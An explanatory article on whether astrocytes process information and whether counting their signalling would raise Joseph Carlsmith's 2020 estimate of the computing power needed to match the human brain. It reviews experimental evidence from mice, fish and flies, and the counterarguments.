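# Glial cells and estimates of the brain's computational power

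## What astrocytes are and how the brain's computing power is estimated

Glial cells are the brain cells that are not neurons. Neuroscientists long regarded them as supporting tissue, but many now hold that one kind, the astrocyte, also processes information. This affects estimates of how much computing power a machine would need to do what the human brain does, because those estimates mostly count neurons and the connections between them. If astrocytes also compute, the estimates may be too low, and forecasts that rely on them may be too early. One such forecast is Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors", a 2020 framework for predicting when advanced AI will arrive.

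*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives one of the most detailed estimates. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) after consulting more than 30 experts. His formula allows for a contribution from glia, but he adds nothing for it. How much that choice matters depends on what astrocytes do and how the formula works.

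### Neurons and glia

A neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals, and a long axon that sends them. At rest, the voltage across its membrane is about −70 millivolts. If incoming signals raise it to about −55, channels in the membrane open and a spike, a brief electrical pulse, runs down the axon. The axon ends at synapses, narrow gaps between one neuron and the next. There the spike can trigger the release of a neurotransmitter, a chemical that crosses the gap and raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage. The size of this effect is the synapse's weight, and neuroscientists usually treat changes in these weights as the core of learning.

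The human brain is usually estimated to have around 86 billion neurons, and it has about as many other cells. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that nobody can properly justify that figure and that the true number could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. Carlsmith rounds to 100 billion, but the exact number makes little difference to his estimate of the brain's computing power, because his final range spans a factor of ten thousand.

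Glia come in three main kinds. Oligodendrocytes wrap axons in myelin, an insulating sheath that makes spikes travel faster. Microglia are the brain's immune cells. Astrocytes, named for their star shape, have fine branches that wrap synapses and blood vessels. Estimates of how common astrocytes are differ. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in astrocytic calcium signaling research*, call them the most numerous glia, but in the counts that Carlsmith gathered they are only 20 to 40% of glia, and in one of those counts oligodendrocytes are 75%. The old textbook ratio of ten glia to every neuron was wrong, and the best methods now give roughly one to one for the whole brain. The ratio varies by region and species. A 2026 count, *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex*, found 1.5 glia per neuron in the human tissue and 0.4 in the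 mouse.

Each astrocyte occupies a territory about 100 to 120 micrometres across that overlaps little with those of its neighbours. According to *The emerging role of astrocytes in spatial cognition, action and Alzheimer’s disease*, astrocyte branches touch about 30% of synapses in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, and lie against 60 to 90% of the receiving spines in the hippocampus, a region central to memory. A single astrocyte may therefore touch hundreds of thousands of synapses.

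### From glue to calcium

The name "glia" comes from the Greek for glue and reflects the first theory of what glia did. According to *The Role of Astrocytes in CNS Disorders*, Rudolf Virchow, the German pathologist who described glia in 1858, believed that it contained no cells and held the neurons in place. Silver stains soon revealed cells in it, and anatomists had named the astrocyte by the end of the century. Researchers then lost interest for decades. Astrocytes lack the sodium channels that produce spikes, so they seemed inert to researchers recording electrical pulses.

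Astrocytes were thought to be inert, but in the early 1980s researchers found that they carry working receptors for glutamate, the brain's main excitatory neurotransmitter. The decisive evidence that they respond to neurotransmitters came in 1990, when Ann Cornell-Bell and colleagues bathed cultured astrocytes in glutamate and saw the calcium inside them rise and travel in waves. Electrodes had missed this chemical response. *Photonics tools begin to clarify astrocyte calcium transients* traces how other groups later obtained the effect in slices of brain tissue and then, by stimulating the senses, in awake animals.

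### The tripartite synapse

An astrocyte's calcium signal is a rise in the calcium level inside the cell. *Mechanisms and Functional Outcomes of Astrocytic Ca2+ Signaling* (Cheli, Angeliu and Paez, 2026) describes the main ways it can begin. In the best-known route, a neuron releases glutamate, and some of it binds to receptors on the astrocyte's fine branches. The receptors switch on an enzyme that makes a small messenger molecule called IP3, which opens channels in the cell's internal calcium store.

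Astrocytes can also generate a calcium signal by clearing used glutamate from the synapse. Their transporter proteins bring in three sodium ions with every glutamate molecule. As sodium builds up, an exchanger in the membrane that normally expels calcium can run backwards and let calcium in. This makes it harder to separate the astrocytes' role in supporting neurons from their role in processing what neurons send.

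Some calcium events also occur without neuronal activity, so an astrocyte's calcium level does not depend only on the activity of nearby synapses.

Where calcium rises in an astrocyte matters as much as whether it rises. A fine branch can act as a compartment, a part of the cell whose calcium level changes independently of the rest. Work by Lines and colleagues, which Cheli and colleagues review, suggests that signals stay local until about 23% of the cell's compartments are active, and then calcium surges through the whole astrocyte. Channels called gap junctions join neighbouring astrocytes, so activity can also spread between them.

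Raised calcium can then cause the astrocyte to release chemicals that affect the neurons, a process called gliotransmission. Glutamate from an astrocyte can strengthen or weaken synapses, including some at a distance from the original activity. D-serine helps to open NMDA receptors, a class of glutamate receptor involved in learning. ATP is converted to adenosine, which makes nearby axon endings release less glutamate. Neuroscientists call the sending neuron, the receiving neuron and the astrocyte branch beside them, taken together, the tripartite synapse.

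Astrocyte calcium signals do not closely resemble spikes. A spike lasts about a millisecond, is roughly all-or-nothing, and travels along an axon to particular synapses. A calcium signal lasts on the order of seconds in a fine branch, and longer when it fills the cell. Its extent varies, and what the astrocyte releases can reach many synapses at once.

Researchers still dispute how much the last step, from astrocyte back to neuron, matters in a living brain. Cheli and colleagues, who think astrocytes are central to brain function, concede that the direct influence of these signals on neuronal activity "remains debated". Imrie and Farhy-Tselnicker (2025), in *Astrocyte regulation of behavioral outputs*, also call the signals' functional relevance unclear. Age complicates the question because mGluR5, a glutamate receptor that drives calcium signals in young animals, declines sharply after the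 third week of life, and a different receptor drives much of the signaling in adults. Results from young tissue may therefore not apply to adults.

### What Carlsmith asks

Estimates usually express the brain's computing power in floating point operations, or FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s means the number of these operations per second, while FLOP alone means a total. The notation 1e15 means a 1 followed by 15 zeros. In 2020, a V100 graphics chip, which cost about $10,000, could perform up to 1e14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could perform about 4e17 FLOP/s.

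Besides FLOP/s, a computer needs memory and a way to move data quickly. Carlsmith sets these aside by assuming both are adequate.

He asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that the human brain can perform, given the right software. He defines a task as a relation between inputs and outputs. One of his examples is reading a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and, within a week, writing a review as good as an average referee's. The question doesn't cover whether the machine would be conscious, or the computation needed to train it, which is separate and much larger.

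Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, looks for FLOP/s budgets that just need to be "big enough, in principle" to do the brain's tasks. Two other questions are easy to confuse with this one. The first is what minimum number of FLOP/s could do those tasks. Carlsmith explains the difference with a bridge. Someone who counts the bricks in an existing brick bridge can learn that 100,000 are enough to build one, but not whether a better design could use half as many. The second question is how many FLOP/s are "equivalent" to the brain. This has no answer until someone specifies what the comparison is for, and the same is true of how many bricks a steel bridge is equivalent to.

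If astrocytes do something the brain's tasks depend on, a computing budget that covers only neurons has not been shown to be enough. But astrocytes would not have to be simulated faithfully, since a crude model would be enough if the tasks were still performed correctly.

### The mechanistic method

Carlsmith considers four methods and puts most weight on the one he calls mechanistic. It adds up the cost of modelling the brain's signalling processes in just enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. The guiding idea is that whatever happens inside a cell matters to the task only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets the signals right can ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry. The formula has three terms:

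**Total FLOP/s = standard neuron signaling + learning + other signaling mechanisms**

Carlsmith uses the term "standard neuron signaling" for the textbook account, in which spikes cross chemical synapses and neurons either fire or do not fire in response.

Carlsmith starts with the brain's 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, each of which he thinks receives between 0.1 and 1 spikes a second. Many earlier estimates assumed a rate closer to 100. His lower rate relies on an energy calculation by Peter Lennie, who found that an average of only 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Multiplying the number of synapses by the rate gives 1e13 to 1e15 spikes arriving at synapses every second.

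In the simplest model, a spike arriving at a synapse adds the synapse's weight to the next neuron's voltage, which is one addition, or one FLOP. Carlsmith's high figure is 100 FLOP per arrival, which covers a published estimate of 40 FLOP for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over time and leaves some room for things he may have missed. The estimate for transmission then runs from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

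Firing decisions, the step from a neuron's inputs to a spike or no spike, take roughly as much computation as synapses do, even though synapses outnumber neurons by a thousand or more to one. This is because Carlsmith counts computation for a synapse only when a spike arrives, about once a second at most, whereas a typical neuron model updates every neuron at every time step, perhaps a thousand times a second. Modeling 1e11 neurons as the very simple units of artificial neural networks, updated every 10 milliseconds, takes 1e13 FLOP/s. A spiking model by Eugene Izhikevich, which uses 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, takes about 1e15. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about 1e17, though Carlsmith suspects that it is more detailed than necessary.

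The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate because nobody knows how the brain learns. He again allows up to 100 FLOP per spike, based on existing learning models and the views of some of his experts.

| Part of the budget | How Carlsmith counts it | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic transmission | 1e14–1e15 synapses × 0.1–1 spikes a second × 1–100 FLOP | 1e13–1e17 |
| Firing decisions | 1e11 neurons × 100–1,000,000 FLOP/s each | 1e13–1e17 |
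| Learning | the same spikes × up to 100 FLOP | below 1e13 to 1e17 |
| Other signaling mechanisms, including glia | no separate figure | nothing added |
| Overall | | 1e13–1e17 |

The overall range is no wider than the ranges it combines because Carlsmith rounds to the nearest power of ten. A strict sum would give about 3e13 to 3e17, which he considers misleadingly precise. Adding an allowance for glia as large as the one for synaptic transmission would not change the rounded range.

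The third term also covers chemical signals that spread widely through the tissue, direct electrical connections between neurons, local electric fields and blood flow. It overlaps with learning, since Carlsmith lists interactions with glia among the influences on how synapses change. His best guess is that all these mechanisms together, glia included, do not meaningfully increase a budget that already covers neurons and learning.

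Within the range, he thinks 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and he puts the chance that the brain's tasks require more than 1e21 at under 10%. The range itself is uncertain. If a model had to update every synapse each millisecond, instead of only when a spike arrives, theLOWER estimate would be 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s. One group needed a seven-layer artificial network to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, and doing the same for the whole brain would take about 2e21 FLOP/s. The method could also overestimate. For a V100 chip, counting one FLOP per transistor per clock cycle gives 2e19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times the chip's actual capacity. Counting components, whether transistors or astrocytes, is a poor guide to computing power when their function is unknown.

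Other people's answers are more scattered still. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a collection of published figures, runs from 1e12 to 1e28.

### Three views of the missing term

Carlsmith gives no figure for glia, and neuroscientists and forecasters disagree about what it should be. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist Carlsmith interviewed, thinks glia are very important for understanding disease but does not believe they are important to computing in the brain. If Zador is right, the figure is zero for biological reasons.

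Carlsmith finds the evidence that glia play at least some role in processing information "fairly strong". But he doubts that reproducing this role would take enough computation to noticeably change estimates of the brain's computing power, mainly because of how many glia there are and how little energy they use.

Others hold that astrocytes do their own computing, which a model made only of neurons would miss. Squires and Park (2025), in *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior*, describe astrocytes as computational units that integrate and modulate what neurons do, and Cheli and colleagues use much the same phrase for the local calcium events inside astrocytes. Experiments on behaving animals can support or undermine this physiological claim, but converting it into FLOP/s requires deciding what to count as a unit. *Astrocytes and neurons exhibit partially shared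 but distinct composite receptive fields*, a 2026 study, leaves open whether the processing happens mainly across many astrocytes or within the compartments of single cells. The brain has fewer astrocytes than neurons, but it could have vastly more astrocyte compartments than neurons.

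## The case that astrocytes compute

The claim that astrocytes compute can mean at least three things. Astrocytes might set the state of a circuit, for example by quieting many synapses at once when an animal is aroused. They might integrate signals over time, keeping a running total of events that neurons signal one by one. Or they might store memories, so that part of what an animal has learned is stored in its astrocytes rather than in its synaptic weights.

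If astrocytes only set states, a model of the brain made only of neurons lacks some slow controls, which a designer could perhaps add with little extra computation. If astrocytes store memories, the model may lack a large part of the brain's memory. The evidence is strongest that astrocytes set states, because researchers have altered astrocytes and seen circuits and behaviour change.

### Setting the state of a circuit

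Much of this evidence concerns norepinephrine, a neuromodulator, which is a chemical that changes how whole groups of cells respond. When something startles or arouses an animal, neurons in a small brainstem region, the locus coeruleus, release norepinephrine across the brain. Quanta Magazine's *Once Thought To Support Neurons, Astrocytes Turn Out To Be in Charge* reports that two teams found in 2013 and 2014 that startling a mouse, with a puff of air or a suddenly moving treadmill, reliably set off calcium waves in its astrocytes. Lights and touches had triggered the waves only some of the time. But a calcium wave that follows norepinephrine might have no effect, and most neuroscientists still assumed that norepinephrine changed circuits by binding to neurons.

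Lefton, Wu and colleagues (2024; published in *Science* in 2025) tested that assumption in slices of adult mouse hippocampus in *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses*. Norepinephrine weakens the synapses there by making axon endings release glutamate less reliably. The team used viruses to delete the gene for the relevant norepinephrine receptor in one type of cell at a time. Norepinephrine weakened the synapses as much as before when the deletion virus was active in almost 90% of the neurons, but the effect disappeared when the virus was active in 76% of the astrocytes. A DNA test suggested that both deletions were incomplete. Incomplete deletion does not easily explain the difference, though, because the measured loss of the gene was smaller in the astrocytes (37%) than in the neurons (46%).

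The team also found that the signal from the astrocyte to the synapse depends on the conversion of ATP to adenosine. In mice that lack the enzyme for the last step, norepinephrine had no effect on the synapses, although adenosine itself still weakened them. When the team used one method to suppress about three quarters of the astrocytes' calcium response, about a fifth of the weakening remained. Lefton and colleagues think this remainder reflects incomplete suppression, but they say norepinephrine may also act directly on neurons to some extent.

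These are causal results, but they come from slices and from one kind of synapse. *Norepinephrine links astrocytic activity to regulation of cortical state*, a 2023 study, reports that deleting the same receptor from astrocytes in the visual cortex of living mice increased the neuronal activity that arousal produces and impaired the synchrony that normally accompanies arousal. This suggests that astrocytes help to resynchronize the cortex after norepinephrine has increased its activity.

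Guttenplan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) found that in fruit flies, the counterpart of norepinephrine determines whether astrocytes respond to other neurotransmitters (*GPCR signaling gates astrocyte responsiveness to neurotransmitters and control of neuronal activity*). Kevin Guttenplan told Quanta Magazine that when he applied this chemical to a dissected fly brain, astrocytes that had not responded to any other neurotransmitter began responding to each one. This is a conditional operation, because one chemical has an effect only if another is present. The rule may not hold for every fly astrocyte, since *Gliotransmission of D-serine promotes thirst-directed behaviors in Drosophila* describes astrocytes in living flies that differed in whether glutamate raised their calcium, lowered it or left it unchanged.

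The gate affects the animal's behavior. According to The Transmitter's *Astrocytes sense neuromodulators to orchestrate neuronal activity and shape behavior*, the astrocytes' greater sensitivity to dopamine increased activity in dopamine-releasing neurons, which fly larvae need to right themselves after being laid on their side. The review *More Than Mortar* describes earlier work from the same laboratory that found astrocytes inhibiting dopamine neurons during startle and when larvae navigate by smell. Astrocytes can therefore either increase or decrease the activity of dopamine neurons.

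### Keeping a running total

A control signal does not require memory of the past. The best evidence that astrocytes accumulate information comes from zebrafish larvae that give up swimming.

A zebrafish larva tends to hold its position in a current by swimming in the direction the scene below it moves. Experimenters can trigger this behavior by fixing the fish in a gel with its tail free and projecting moving stripes beneath it. In the normal condition, each swim shifts the stripes as though the fish had moved forward, while in the futile condition, swimming has no effect on the stripes. The fish then swims harder at first and, typically after about 20 seconds, stops for tens of seconds before trying again.

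Mu, Bennett and colleagues (2019), in *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior*, imaged the brains of fish as their attempts to swim failed and they gave up. Norepinephrine neurons fired as swims failed, and calcium built up in radial astroglia, the fish's counterpart of astrocytes, in parallel with the number of failed attempts. The team also tested whether this correlation was causal. Activating the astrocytes made fish stop promptly. Fish whose astrocytes the team had disabled with a laser spent about half as much time passive, so either some astrocytes survived or the fish has another way of giving up. Quanta Magazine overstates this result when it writes that these fish "never stopped swimming".

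In a follow-up in *Science*, *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025) studied how the astrocytes stop the swimming. They showed that the norepinephrine neurons drive both the early burst of effort and the later passivity, through different receptors. A drug that blocks α1 receptors reduced passivity in 14 fish compared with 16 controls but left the burst intact, while a drug that blocks β receptors strongly reduced the burst. Because α1 receptors are not confined to astrocytes, the team also bred fish whose astrocytes alone carried a pump that expels calcium. Those fish released less ATP during futile swimming and stayed passive for less time.

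From there the chain resembles the one in the mouse, except that the adenosine excites a group of hindbrain neurons that suppress swimming. Blocking the conversion reduced passivity, as did blocking one type of adenosine receptor or giving caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors in general. Chen and colleagues also shortened the period of vigorous swimming by activating the astrocytes with light, and lengthened it by blocking the astrocytes' calcium response with a drug.

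So astrocyte calcium helps determine when the fish quits. The idea that astrocytes also count the failures rests mainly on recordings in which calcium rises as failures accumulate. Engineers call this a leaky integrator with a threshold, a very small computation in which a quantity rises with each failure, drains away slowly, and triggers an action when it gets high enough.

Mouse experiments suggest that astrocytes can also turn one input into more than one signal. In *Multi-timescale Computation by Astrocytes*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied Bergmann glia, the astrocytes that surround the main output neurons of the cerebellum. Thirsty mice learned over 15 days to go from a trigger zone at one end of a 60-centimetre track to a reward zone at the other, and wait there two seconds for sugar water. An optical fibre recorded the combined calcium level of many Bergmann glia.

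The recordings contained slow ramps around the time of licking and brief transients as the mice crossed particular zone boundaries. Both signals developed with training, and norepinephrine levels followed similar patterns. A drug that blocks α1 receptors reduced the slow signals and spared the fast ones, while a drug that blocks α2 receptors did the reverse. Li and colleagues conclude that the astrocytes split a single norepinephrine signal into a slow component that maintains behavioural states and a fast one that reinforces responses to events.

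There is better evidence that the two signals are separate than that they have separate functions. To disrupt the fast signal, the team stimulated the Bergmann glia with light whenever a mouse crossed a boundary. Six stimulated mice took longer to reach the reward zone and licked less productively than five controls. The same pulses had no effect when delivered every ten seconds, whatever the mouse was doing, so the timing mattered. But the stimulation added astrocyte activity rather than removing the fast signal. To disrupt the slow signal, the team gave six mice the α1 blocker. The mice moved more slowly between zones and completed fewer trials, but the drug acts on every cell with the receptor, including neurons.

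In brain slices, the α2 blocker, which suppresses the fast calcium signal, strengthened one of the inputs to the cerebellum's output neurons. But a calcium pump placed in the astrocytes weakened the same input. If the drug worked by quieting astrocytes, one would expect both to change the input in the same direction.

Astrocytes may integrate signals over space as well as time. Benoit, Volterra and colleagues reported in 2025 that leaflets, the thinnest extensions of an astrocyte, form domains that combine input from several synapses. On a much larger scale, a map published in *Nature* in 2026 shows networks of connected astrocytes running between distant regions of the mouse brain, though the anatomy alone does not establish what travels through them.

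### Could astrocytes store memories?

The "astroengram" proposal is that particular groups of astrocytes hold part of a memory. The name comes from "engram", the physical trace that a memory leaves in the brain. The best experimental support for the proposal comes from *Learning-associated astrocyte ensembles regulate memory recall* (Williamson et al., 2024). Williamson and colleagues marked the hippocampal astrocytes that were active when mice learned to fear a place. Reactivating those astrocytes later made the mice freeze in a place they had no reason to fear.

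This shows that astrocytes can trigger recall, but not that they contain the memory. A cell can also be necessary for memory without storing anything. Squires and Park describe how norepinephrine prompts hippocampal astrocytes to release lactate, a fuel that neurons use while forming memories. If an experimenter disables the astrocytes and the animal forgets, the neurons may have run short of energy.

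The boldest version of the storage claim is theoretical. Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov (2025), in *Neuron–astrocyte associative memory*, built a mathematical network that retrieves a whole memory from a fragment of it. It has N neurons, a synapse for each pair of neurons, and an astrocyte branch around each synapse. That makes about N² synapses and N² branches. The model follows the activity of neuron *i*, written xᵢ, the state of the synapse between neurons *i* and *j*, written sᵢⱼ, and the calcium in the branch around that synapse, written pᵢⱼ. Without constants and outside inputs, the equations are:

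**τₙ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ g(sᵢⱼ) φ(xⱼ)**

**τₛ dsᵢⱼ/dt = −sᵢⱼ + f(xᵢ, xⱼ, pᵢⱼ)**

**τₚ dpᵢⱼ/dt = −pᵢⱼ + κ(sᵢⱼ) + Σₖₗ Tᵢⱼₖₗ ψ(pₖₗ)**

The τ terms set how quickly each quantity changes, and g, φ, f, κ and ψ are fixed response curves. In the first equation, a neuron's activity decays unless other neurons drive it through their synapses. In the second, the state of a synapse depends on its two neurons and on the calcium in the branch around it. In the third, calcium in a branch depends on the synapse there and on calcium in all the other branches. Tᵢⱼₖₗ is how strongly the branch at synapse *kl* influences the branch at synapse *ij*. Each of the N² branches can influence each of the others, so there are about N⁴ such couplings, and these store the memories.

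A memory in this model is a pattern of +1s and −1s across the neurons. Storing it means adding the product of its values at neurons *i*, *j*, *k* and *l* to Tᵢⱼₖₗ. With suitable response curves and symmetric couplings, the network has an "energy" that can only fall as it runs, and stored patterns are at the low points. If the network starts from a damaged version of a memory, it settles into the complete one.

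The capacity follows from the shape of that energy, to which each memory contributes the fourth power of its overlap with the current activity. In the classic Hopfield network, which has only neurons and synapses, each memory contributes the square. When the neuron-astrocyte network is in a stored pattern, its overlap with that pattern is N, so the force holding each neuron in place grows as N³, because the derivative of a fourth power is a cube. An unrelated memory overlaps by only about √N, so it exerts a force of about N^1.5 in a random direction. The random forces from K other memories add up to about √K × N^1.5. Recall works as long as this noise stays below N³, which allows K to grow roughly as N³. The same reasoning gives a K proportional to N for the Hopfield network, where the limit is about 0.14N in practice.

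The network has on the order of N² units, counting neurons, synapses and branches, so the number of memories per unit grows in proportion to N. Kozachkov and colleagues contrast this with earlier biological versions of such high-capacity memories, in which the number of memories per neuron stayed constant as the network grew. By changing the pattern of couplings, they can also obtain a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, as a limiting case.

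The astrocyte raises capacity by adding many more adjustable couplings. N³ memories of N bits each come to N⁴ bits, or about one bit for each of the N⁴ couplings, and a Hopfield network also stores a fixed fraction of a bit per coupling. A real astrocyte may not have enough couplings. One that touches 100,000 synapses would need some ten billion separately adjustable couplings among its branches, and a way to adjust them during learning. Calcium spreading through a branching cell mostly reaches neighbouring branches, so independent links between all pairs seem unlikely, and a sparser set would store less.

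Kozachkov and colleagues claim that astrocytes add storage, but not that they carry out more operations per second, although simulating the couplings would require arithmetic. Nobody has yet found a memory in the calcium couplings of a real astrocyte. One test would be to block calcium's movement between an astrocyte's branches, leave the synapses alone, and see whether recall suffers.

A 2026 network from Li and colleagues also couples neurons, synapses and astrocytes, but it uses its 16 astrocytic units to estimate how much reward to expect, while its 16 neuronal units choose actions. Trained on a simulated version of the mouse task, it learned faster and more steadily than two standard recurrent networks, and its astrocytic units developed both quick responses and slow ramps. Li and colleagues overstate how strongly this suggests that real astrocytes perform the same computation. They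 gave the astrocytic units slow dynamics in advance and read the reward estimate directly from them, so the division of labour was partly built in. The comparison also covers only one simple task, with the same training settings for all three networks.

### Do astrocytes release transmitters in a living brain?

Nearly all of these accounts depend on astrocytes sending signals back to neurons, a process called gliotransmission. In 2018 the *Journal of Neuroscience* published opposing articles on whether this happens. Fiacco and McCarthy argued, in the words of their title, that gliotransmission "does not occur under physiological conditions". Savtchouk and Volterra took the opposing view in *Gliotransmission: Beyond Black-and-White*.

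The sceptics' most troublesome evidence came from genetic experiments. *Volume transmission signalling via astrocytes*, a 2014 review, describes the two main ones. In one, researchers gave mouse astrocytes a foreign receptor that let them raise calcium in those cells without directly stimulating the neurons. In the other, they deleted the channel that lets calcium out of the astrocytes' main internal store. Neither experiment notably changed excitatory transmission in hippocampal slices. Fiacco and McCarthy added that adult astrocytes seemed to lack much of the machinery that neurons use to release transmitter, and that many positive results came from young tissue or unnaturally strong stimulation.

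Savtchouk and Volterra answered that these methods were too crude. Deleting the channel leaves some calcium signals in the fine branches, where astrocytes contact synapses, and flooding a cell with calcium may not reproduce the local signal that causes release. The choice of method can change the result. In an example from the 2014 review, freeing calcium directly inside astrocytes triggered glutamate release, while activating the foreign receptor did not.

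Later findings have strengthened the case that astrocytes release glutamate, but only for some astrocytes. De Ceglia, Volterra and colleagues (2023), in *Specialized astrocytes mediate glutamatergic gliotransmission in the CNS*, found that a subgroup of hippocampal astrocytes has the machinery to release glutamate and does so in under a second. If only some astrocytes can do this, experiments that averaged over many would easily have missed it.

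The most persuasive evidence for ATP comes from zebrafish, because the release occurred while the animals were behaving. Chen and colleagues found that ATP rose after calcium rose in astrocytes, that every astrocyte calcium event came with a rise in ATP, and that neuronal activity predicted ATP poorly. Expelling calcium from the astrocytes reduced the release. After a drug had silenced the neurons, stimulating the astrocytes with another drug or through an engineered receptor still raised ATP. The source is still disputed in other settings. A 2012 paper by Lovatt and colleagues attributed adenosine's feedback inhibition of excitatory activity to adenosine released by neurons, and Chen and colleagues call the behavioural relevance of astrocytic release controversial in many cases.

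The old negative results and the new positive ones may both be right. When Lefton and colleagues suppressed the astrocytes' calcium response, the synapses behaved normally until norepinephrine arrived. An experimenter who tested only ordinary transmission would have concluded that the astrocytes did nothing.

### Is slow modulation much of a computation?

Even if we accept all the causal evidence that astrocytes matter, we can't infer from it how much they compute. The fish keeps struggling for longer without the astrocytes' signal, but the signal could still be simple. The astrocytes turn swimming off for tens of seconds, and Chen and colleagues describe their activation by norepinephrine as "widespread and quite synchronized". A signal that changes slowly and is nearly the same everywhere carries little information, and a few extra variables added to a model of the fish's neurons might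 reproduce its effect.

This argument is weaker against the idea that astrocytes store information, since a slow medium can still hold a great deal. It also assumes that the signals are uniform. Chen and colleagues suggest that the same norepinephrine signal could have different effects in different places, because local activity might alter the astrocytes' sensitivity and regions might differ in their enzymes and adenosine receptors. They did not test this.

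There is some direct evidence that calcium activity varies within a single astrocyte. In *Astrocytes and neurons exhibit partially shared but distinct composite receptive fields*, researchers played recorded mouse calls to anaesthetised mice and imaged calcium in the auditory cortex. Half of the calcium events covered less than 52 square micrometres, a small part of one astrocyte's territory. Nearby sites within an astrocyte were mostly independent or weakly correlated. But most events had no consistent relation to the sound. Of 231 sites that responded repeatedly, 59 passed the test for tuning to particular features of the calls. Because the experiment was observational, it cannot show that any neuron used what those sites encoded.

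An astrocyte with independent compartments could process far more information than one with a single, slowly changing signal. The behavioural experiments cannot show whether neurons depend on that independence, because the researchers activated or silenced whole populations of astrocytes at once. A model with one calcium value per region could fit the results about as well as a model with thousands of values per cell.

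## Carlsmith's case that glia add little, and the replies

Carlsmith accepts that astrocytes influence behaviour. His list of evidence begins with an experiment, published the year before his report, in which astrocytes help a zebrafish give up swimming. He asks the narrower question of whether including glia would meaningfully increase a computing budget that already covers neurons and learning. He credits Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of Anthropic, with stressing this distinction.

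A mechanism can be indispensable and still take little compute to model. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Anthony Zador, September 12, 2019* (2019), Zador says of neuromodulators that a signal that goes everywhere at once may matter a great deal but takes few bits to specify. Because Carlsmith rounds to the nearest power of ten, glia would change a figure of 1e15 FLOP/s only if they required more than twice as much compute as everything already included in it.

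Carlsmith's best guess is that the brain's other signaling mechanisms, including glia, require less computation than standard neuron signaling. He argues that each is slower, less precise in space, no more common, or less clearly relevant to the brain's tasks. He treats these criteria as rules of thumb, and some apply to glia better than others.

### Speed and spatial precision

Other things being equal, slow parts process less information per second than fast ones, and most astrocyte signals are slow. Most calcium changes take seconds or longer, and some appear only after sustained stimulation, although Carlsmith cites some responses that began about 120 milliseconds after nearby neurons became active. *Glial Signaling* (2015), a page by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, relies on a measurement of much slower signalling. In 1998 Newman and Zahs prodded glia in a rat's retina and saw calcium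 waves spread at about 14 micrometres a second, roughly a million times slower than a spike. That is the speed of a wave passing from cell to cell, so it is weak evidence of how soon a glial cell's branch responds to the synapse it wraps.

Slowness also matters less in Carlsmith's estimate than it might seem, because he counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. A model that updated an astrocyte compartment once a second would update it as often as a busy synapse. Even if each compartment needs few updates, there could be many compartments. Adam Marblestone, an adviser to Open Philanthropy on neuroscience, raised the possibility that slow chemical signals in general are so numerous, and have so many possible states, that modelling them still takes a lot of computation.

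Eve Marder, who studies the small circuits that drive a crab's stomach, doubts that fast and slow processes separate so neatly. According to Open Philanthropy's published notes, she thinks the separation is due in large part to the length of experiments and the limits of old computers, and that in the brain the two kinds of process influence each other. If so, a model might have to update some slow variables as often as fast ones, though a good programmer could often avoid this.

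The rule about spatial precision hardly applies to glia, because a calcium signal can stay within one part of an astrocyte, as Carlsmith accepts. He quotes a 2012 review in which Min and colleagues distinguish calcium events about 4 micrometres across, perhaps set off by a single synapse, from events about 12 micrometres across that several neighbouring synapses produce together.

This distinguishes glia from some other mechanisms on Carlsmith's list. Barak Pearlmutter, another of his experts, thought the brain's local electric fields would add little computation because a model could use one number for the field at thousands of synapses. That argument doesn't apply to an astrocyte whose branches respond separately. But Carlsmith's rule concerns sending individual messages as well as receiving them. An astrocyte that responds to each synapse separately might still release adenosine that spreads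 over many synapses, and a model might then need only the pooled result.

### Counting cells

AI Impacts looked for the research behind the old ten-to-one ratio of glia to neurons and could not find it. In 2016 von Bartheld and colleagues traced how the related claim of a trillion glia had arisen and spread, and put the true number between 40 and 130 billion. Their evidence included counts from a newer technique, the isotropic fractionator, in which researchers dissolve brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei and count a sample. *Brain Energy Metabolism in Ischemic Stroke* still repeats the old ratio.

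Carlsmith gives a higher ratio for the cerebral cortex, about three glia per neuron. That figure includes the white matter underneath, where many of the glia are oligodendrocytes. For the grey matter alone, where most synapses are, von Bartheld and colleagues give a ratio of about 1.5, which agrees with the newer human count in *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex*.

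The ratio of glia to neurons rises from 0.18 in the worm *C. elegans* to 0.4 in the rat's cortex and 1.4 in the human cortex, and some researchers have read this as a sign that glia contribute to intelligence. But larger brains may simply need more support cells. *Human astrocytes*, a review that gives these figures, also reports that glia make up about 80% of cells in the brains of African elephants and whales.

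Only some types of glia plausibly compute. Carlsmith puts astrocytes at 20 to 40% of glia, but warns that the counts behind this estimate may be unreliable. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports averages of 4.8 billion astrocytes among 27.9 billion neocortical glia in women (17%) and 7.8 billion among 38.9 billion in men (20%), which are at or just below the bottom of that range. Carlsmith also considers the cells that develop into oligodendrocytes, some of which receive synapses from neurons and fire spikes. These cells make up only 2 to 8% of cells in the cortex, so even if modeling each one took as much computation as modeling a neuron, they would barely change the total.

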